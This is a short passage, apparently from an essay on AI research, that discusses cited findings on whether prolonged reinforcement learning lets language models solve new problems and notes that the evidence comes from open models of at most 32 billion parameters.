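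A long enough training run might build up many such steps. Yang cites a report that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues also think that more training, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might lead to new abilities. Their results and Yang's come from openly released models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they cannot rule out new abilities in frontier models trained with much more reinforcement learning.
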